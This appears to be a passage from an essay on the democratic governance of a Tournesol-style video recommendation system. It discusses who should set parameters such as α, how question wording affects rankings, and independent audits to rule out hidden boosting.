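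Not every setting needs a vote. Engineers can decide whether the trust calculation stops at an error of one hundred-millionth, because residents have no reason to care. Residents do have a stake in α, which determines how large a minority must be to keep a film off the front page. A panel of residents drawn by lot could hear from townspeople and villagers before recommending a value. A small committee that publishes its reasons and allows appeals seems more practical than a poll for the domain list, which requires checking how institutions issue addresses.

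The panel could also test its options on real data. Tournesol publishes its code and its public comparisons, so a site built the same way could recalculate its rankings under several values of α and show the panel the results. But if panel members saw the titles, they might choose the value that helped the videos they liked, so the organisers could first show them only how many videos each group would gain or lose.

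The wording of the question is another setting. Hoang and colleagues offered ten criteria in 2021 but showed new contributors only one, whether a video "should be largely recommended", to avoid overwhelming them. They expected most people to judge by a criterion's name without reading its full description. Changing the question to "Would you watch this again?" could therefore alter the ranking more than a small change in β would, without changing any calculation.

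Publishing the settings also doesn't prove that the operators use them. Hoang and colleagues cite TikTok's "heating button", which let employees make any video go viral and accounted for 1 to 2% of the platform's recommendations. Anyone can check Tournesol's calculations on public comparisons, but not on private ones. To show that it has no such button, the broadcaster would have to let an independent auditor rerun the whole pipeline on both the public and private data and compare the result with what the front page shows.
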